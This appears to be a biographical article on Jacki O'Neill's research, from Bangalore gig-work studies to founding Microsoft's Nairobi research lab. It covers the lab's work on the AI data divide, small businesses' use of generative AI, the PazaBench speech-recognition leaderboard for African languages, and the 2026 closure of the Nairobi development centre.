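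Quartz reported the same problem elsewhere in India. *Why Ola drivers and customers hate its mobile wallet* describes how Ola fined a driver named Manoj about 500 rupees for taking his family beyond the Lucknow city limits, and took the money from his Ola wallet without telling him. He found out three days later, when his balance was negative, and stopped carrying customers who wanted to pay with the wallet. *Making Digital Money “Work” for Low-Income Users* (Muralidhar, 2019) likewise describes drivers treating cash and wallet money as different things with different uses.

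The argument is convincing about Ola but harder to apply to the loans. Several drivers were glad to be saving through the scheme, although they couldn't touch the money until they had paid off the loan. Another, who paid weekly, said he couldn't save up for monthly payments because he would spend the money on something else. He preferred weekly payments even though they left him less control over his earnings. O'Neill and her co-authors could answer that this arrangement suited him and that he could explain a bad week to his collector, whereas Manoj learned of his fine only afterwards. But then what matters is who sets the limits and whether they will listen, which is much harder to measure than the number of people with bank accounts.

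Muralidhar and colleagues won the 2019 David B. Martin Award, the best-paper prize of the European Conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work, for a paper published in the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*.

### Is it development?

At Microsoft Research India, O'Neill began to doubt that ICT4D was a sensible category. She told ACM ByteCast that she had designed technology for low-paid workers in Europe and the United States before doing the same in India, but only the work in India counted as ICT4D, which "gave me some problems philosophically". Over the years she went back to thinking of herself as someone who builds workplace technology and happened to be doing so in India.

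The loan study gives her some support. O'Neill and colleagues compare the drivers' trouble with topping up to findings from earlier research on Japan, where people had several kinds of digital money that were largely cut off from one another. They conclude that good incomes and a digital economy don't solve the problem. They also suggest that richer countries could learn from the Bangalore collectors. European and American lenders use credit ratings to exclude people who might struggle to pay, and leave most of those they accept to manage alone.

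There is still a good case for keeping the category. A designer in Bangalore had to deal with cash incomes, users who couldn't read and phones without internet access, often all at once. ICT4D researchers had already worked out how to design for such conditions, and Prayana relied on their findings on screens without text and people who use a phone on someone else's behalf. Development researchers also ask whether people end up freer and better off, which is a broader question than whether a tool helps them do their jobs. The 2019 paper considers this broader question and compares its argument with the economist Amartya Sen's view of development as the expansion of human freedoms.

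The label may also have helped O'Neill, since researchers in a field devoted to low-income communities take for granted the aim she had to defend at Xerox.

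## Founding and running Microsoft's research lab in Nairobi

### The pitch

When O'Neill left Xerox, she told some colleagues that she was going to set up a research centre in Africa, though she had no idea how. Her chance came in May 2019, when Microsoft announced the Africa Development Centre (ADC), with software engineering sites in Nairobi and Lagos. The company planned to spend $100 million on it over five years, according to Techweez's *Microsoft Shuts Down Africa Development Centre in Nairobi* (2026). Microsoft had research labs in several parts of the world but did very little research in Africa, and O'Neill thought the new sites could also house researchers.

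She knew nobody at the ADC. She told Microsoft Research's podcast that she made a small set of slides and talked about the idea to everyone she could, including anyone who visited India. At the end of February 2020 she flew from an event in Barcelona to Nairobi and then Lagos, to decide which would suit a lab better. She chose Nairobi, where Jack Ngare, who ran the ADC, was enthusiastic. She got the funding in March and isn't sure she would have got it two weeks later, once it was clear how bad Covid would be. She moved that September, partly because her children are Cameroonian and she wanted them to spend some time in Africa.

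The lab, then called the Microsoft Africa Research Institute, opened publicly in March 2022, when the ADC moved into new offices in Nairobi's Dunhill Towers. Microsoft (2022) reported that the ADC had more than 450 staff. TechArena's *Microsoft Africa Research Institute Opens at the ADC offices in Nairobi* (2022), a sponsored article, lists health, work and society as the institute's three areas. The institute's researchers had already finished a first project, on how small and medium-sized African businesses had changed the way they worked since Covid. They were working on language technology for Swahili and for Sheng, a Nairobi slang that mixes Swahili and English.

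In May 2024 the institute became Microsoft Research Africa, Nairobi. Microsoft Research described this as a "move to Microsoft Research" that reflected the team's "important foundational work", so the institute probably moved within the company as well as changing its name. Foundational work is a slightly odd reason to give for a lab that O'Neill had set up to do applied research, though Microsoft Research also promised that the team would stay close to products.

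### Beside the engineers

O'Neill told ACM ByteCast that she put the lab inside an engineering centre to bring research closer to engineering. The lab's researchers work on immediate product needs and on problems one to five years away. They apply advances from labs with longer horizons to problems they find in the world.

She also wanted several disciplines in one team. Some of the researchers specialise in machine learning and others in human-computer interaction, often with a social science background, and they work with designers and engineers. When she interviewed candidates, one of her big questions was whether they could bear to have people from other fields criticise and misunderstand their ideas, which she admits can be "really painful". In early 2024 the team was testing a small app built on a language model, and the engineers went into the field too, as Xerox's colour technologists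 had done years before.

HCI researchers, O'Neill included, used to ask technical people to listen to them. She now thinks they must also join the machine-learning teams, because engineers make some decisions about a model's design long before a designer sees it, and those decisions limit what anyone can do with the model later. She gives the example of Richard Banks, a designer at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, who has embedded himself in such teams.

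O'Neill, who had doubts about ICT4D as a category, insisted that the lab was not an ICT4D centre. She wanted it to work on whatever matters to both Africa and Microsoft. On this view, even health and sustainability are workplace problems, because the technology is usually for a nurse or somebody else doing a job.

Her aims for the lab were partly commercial. She told Microsoft Research's podcast that she hoped it would become so clearly useful to the company that it could exist without her. She also said she would love to help grow Microsoft's African market, since it wasn't particularly big, but didn't see this as the only measure of success. She suggested on ACM ByteCast that people who care about sustainable development may want to stop "viewing everything as a market".

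A lab that has to matter to both Africa and Microsoft will find some projects much easier to justify than others. The Nairobi lab's early work on languages suited both, whereas a project useful to Kenyans that Microsoft could never sell would have been harder to defend. The researchers tested models in different languages with colleagues in India, and advised the team releasing Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, around the world. Some safeguards in such products depend on lists of words, and O'Neill points out that translating an English list isn't enough, because each language needs its own.

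### The data divide

"Data divide" is O'Neill's term for the unequal representation of regions, languages and kinds of knowledge in the data that companies use to train AI. She treats it as a newer part of the digital divide, alongside unequal access to devices and infrastructure. Most training data is in English, and much of it comes from the United States and other rich countries. Models therefore work best in English and worst in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech available for training.

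Better language skills would only partly solve this. O'Neill said on Microsoft Research's podcast that she expected models to become quite good even at smaller languages such as Luo, which is spoken in Kenya. But if a model just translates English content into Luo, she said, "that's not necessarily what we want". Such a model could produce perfect Luo that still reflects American assumptions about the world.

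Collecting more data about Africa won't necessarily help either, because that depends on who collects the data and why. O'Neill says particular organisations gather most of the existing data, and they record a lot about poverty, disease and forced migration but little about stories, creativity, wealth or innovation. A model could learn all these facts and still give a distorted picture of the continent. Local and indigenous knowledge is often missing altogether, because language models learn from written text available online.

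She told ACM ByteCast that she had no easy solution. It might involve different training data or something built on top of a model, and one of her colleagues imagined separate African models, like those that companies train for call centres. She had also heard of a project with the Indian government to collect data from every region of India, and wondered if African countries could do the same. Somebody would still have to choose which knowledge to include, and that choice is as much political as technical.

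### Doctors and ticket offices

O'Neill's lab works on generative AI for health care, but she is wary of some plans for using it. She approves of AI that helps health workers do more, because nearly every country has too few of them. She doesn't want a world where people in rich countries see a doctor while people in poor ones "have to rely on generative AI".

Her examples show technology helping clinicians do more. Nurses she studied in India asked for less documentation and more time to nurse, and she thinks speech interfaces could let them record a patient's vital signs without stopping their work. In Ghana, visiting plastic surgeons spend a couple of weeks a year on difficult operations at a local hospital. A Microsoft project uses augmented reality to let them hold consultations before and after surgery remotely, so they can spend the whole visit operating while local staff assist and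 learn. The project also had an unplanned benefit for patients, who could now see the operation on a screen. Many had previously signed consent forms without really understanding what the operation involved.

This is an attractive idea where there is a clinician for AI to support. Someone who can't reach a clinician may have no source of advice except a chatbot, and keeping AI in a supporting role would not help that person. O'Neill's worry makes more sense over the long term, if governments come to accept chatbots as a permanent substitute for doctors and train fewer of them. She doesn't say what she would offer patients without a clinician in the meantime.

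She has a related objection to automation in general. Her team found that small African businesses relied on personal relationships, which had helped them survive the pandemic. The team called this "social texture". Owners who had adopted digital tools were excited by their new data but wanted to balance it against those relationships. O'Neill contrasts this with Britain's plans to remove staff from railway ticket offices, which would be hardest on disabled and elderly passengers. She thinks the change would make everybody's day a little worse, because brief exchanges with a cashier or bus driver are good for people, though the benefit is hard to measure.

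### Small businesses and their drafts

O'Neill was more optimistic about small businesses. Many can't afford a designer or an accountant, but she said on Microsoft Research's podcast that they might now have one "in their pocket", since most work from a mobile phone. Their customers often deal with them by chat, and a language model could turn those messages into usable records. In early 2024 she said on ACM ByteCast that her lab had just studied small businesses using generative AI, and that they loved it and were finding "massive productivity gains".

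That was presumably the study reported in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026), on which O'Neill is the last of four authors. The researchers interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. Their account is more cautious than hers. Workers said that making an AI draft good enough to send to a client was usually harder than getting the draft.

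Abdulhamid and colleagues call this effort "release work". Workers checked drafts against their profession's standards, looked for real sources when the AI's references failed, and decided which tasks they would never give the AI. Because one person can do all of this alone, the researchers distinguish it from coordinating with colleagues, a much older subject in CSCW.

Other failures were specific to the place. The AI lacked information about local institutions and rules, handled local languages and accents poorly, and produced unconvincing images and voices of African people. Workers rewrote the text in their own voice, gave the AI more constraints, added local sources, or tried another tool. Sometimes they gave up because fixing the output took more effort than it was worth. The researchers conclude that making AI cheap and easy to use doesn't by itself "democratise" skilled work. People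 must also be able to produce something locally credible without spending too much time or taking too much risk.

In the ACM ByteCast interview, O'Neill attributed all of these businesses' challenges to the data divide. She pointed out that they worked in English, so language could not be the whole explanation. The published findings support her claim for the problems with local institutions and images, but not for every challenge, because a lawyer in London would also have to check for false references.

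The interviews may have missed the most routine difficulties, which O'Neill thinks people seldom mention when interviewed. The researchers recorded what workers said about their gains but did not time their work. The interviews are from 2023 and the paper appeared in October 2026, so some of the failures may have become less common, though somebody will probably still need to take responsibility for what goes to a client.

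O'Neill also worked on these questions through policy. According to her Microsoft Research profile, she led the white paper *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* (2024), a joint project with the African Union and Oxford University. The African Union's involvement matters because it can reach governments that are unlikely to read a CSCW paper. The profile calls the white paper "landmark" but doesn't name any policy it changed. AI has progressed rapidly in the two years since, so the paper is best read as a record of how people saw the subject in 2024.

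### Speech recognition in 39 languages

For voice to become as important as O'Neill expects, software has to recognize speech in African languages. PazaBench, a public leaderboard from her lab, compares how well speech-recognition models do this. In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 publicly available models on 39 African languages. They used nearly 200,000 utterances from six existing collections of recordings and ran every model on the same type of processor.

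They scored accuracy mainly by word error rate and character error rate. The word error rate is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if the model adds enough words. The character error rate is the same calculation for characters, so a slight misspelling counts for less.

| Model | Character error rate | Word error rate | Seconds of audio transcribed per second |
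|---|---|---|---|
| omniASR-LLM-7B | 9% | 34% | 7.5 |
| omniASR-CTC-7B | 11% | 39% | 128 |
| mms-1b-all | 16% | 52% | 304 |
| paza-Phi-4-MM | 46% | 96% | 40 |
| parakeet-tdt-0.6b-v3 | 48% | 97% | 2,182 |

These figures are medians across the languages. Even the most accurate model by character error rate gets about a third of the words wrong, which would be tiresome in a chat with a customer and dangerous in a patient's notes. That model comes from Omnilingual ASR, a family that covers more than 1,600 languages. Another design from the same family makes only slightly more errors and runs about 17 times as fast, so it might be the better choice for a business that has to pay for computing. However, all the speeds were measured on a powerful data-centre processor, and the small businesses O'Neill studied mostly use phones.

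Paza-Phi-4-MM, which shares the benchmark's name, ranked only twelfth. The researchers evidently didn't design the test to favor it, but a median across 39 languages would also obscure good results in just a few of them.

The results complicate the idea of a data divide, because Arabic has far more data than most of the other languages but had the highest character error rate, at over 90%. Amharic and Tamazight also did badly. Muchai and colleagues conclude that a language's script and spelling can matter more than the amount of training data. Their choice of models may partly explain the results. Nineteen of the 52 were trained only on English and would presumably transcribe Arabic speech in Latin letters, getting nearly every character wrong. When the researchers repeated their statistical tests without those models, the main conclusions held, although the differences between language families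 became slightly smaller.

According to her Microsoft Research profile, O'Neill co-created PazaBench, but she isn't among the PazaBench paper's four authors. She may have worked on the leaderboard, which was public before the paper, or guided the project as director. The profile also calls PazaBench the first speech-recognition leaderboard for African low-resource languages. That seems inconsistent with the paper, where Muchai and colleagues cite SimbaBench, a 2025 benchmark with speech data from 61 African languages and its own leaderboard. Their own claim to be first is narrower and rests on comparing different model designs for both accuracy and speed.

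### An award and a closure

O'Neill received the ACM SIGCHI Societal Impact Award in 2026. According to her Microsoft Research profile, she has spent her career on research that "centres the people most affected by technology", including gig workers, rickshaw drivers and small businesses.

Employees at the Nairobi ADC told the news site CIO Africa that staff learned on 12 October of the same year that their centre was to close. According to Techweez, the employees all said that everyone at the centre had heard their jobs were going. *Microsoft's Africa Development Centre in Nairobi is inexplicably closing down* (Thome, 2026) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who said that "proposed changes", part of a global restructuring, had "impacted the engineering department in Kenya", but that the company would continue to operate and keep employees in the country. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor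 denied that the centre was closing. The next day, Capital FM reported that Microsoft would close only part of it (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026).

The extent of the job losses is also uncertain. Wakoba (2026), in *Microsoft's Nairobi Engineering Hub Closes, Puts 400 Jobs at Risk*, wrote that fewer than 10 of roughly 400 employees might remain, but named no source for either figure. Microsoft had not given a final number or a closing date. Kenya's technology minister, William Kabogo, met a Microsoft delegation on the day staff heard the news and urged it to protect the engineering jobs.

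Microsoft closed its Lagos centre in May 2024, the same month it renamed O'Neill's lab, and said Nairobi would not be affected. Because O'Neill had chosen Nairobi over Lagos, the lab could work alongside Microsoft engineers for at least two more years.

As of 13 October 2026, Microsoft had not said whether the changes would affect the research lab, according to Wakoba. Because the lab now belongs to Microsoft Research, it could stay open without the engineering centre, but it would lose the neighbours O'Neill had chosen it for. In November, Muchai and colleagues still gave their affiliation as Microsoft Research Africa, Nairobi. This is only weak evidence that the lab remained open, since authors normally name the place where they did the work. O'Neill's position is also unclear, because the profile that lists her as director is undated and doesn't mention the closure.
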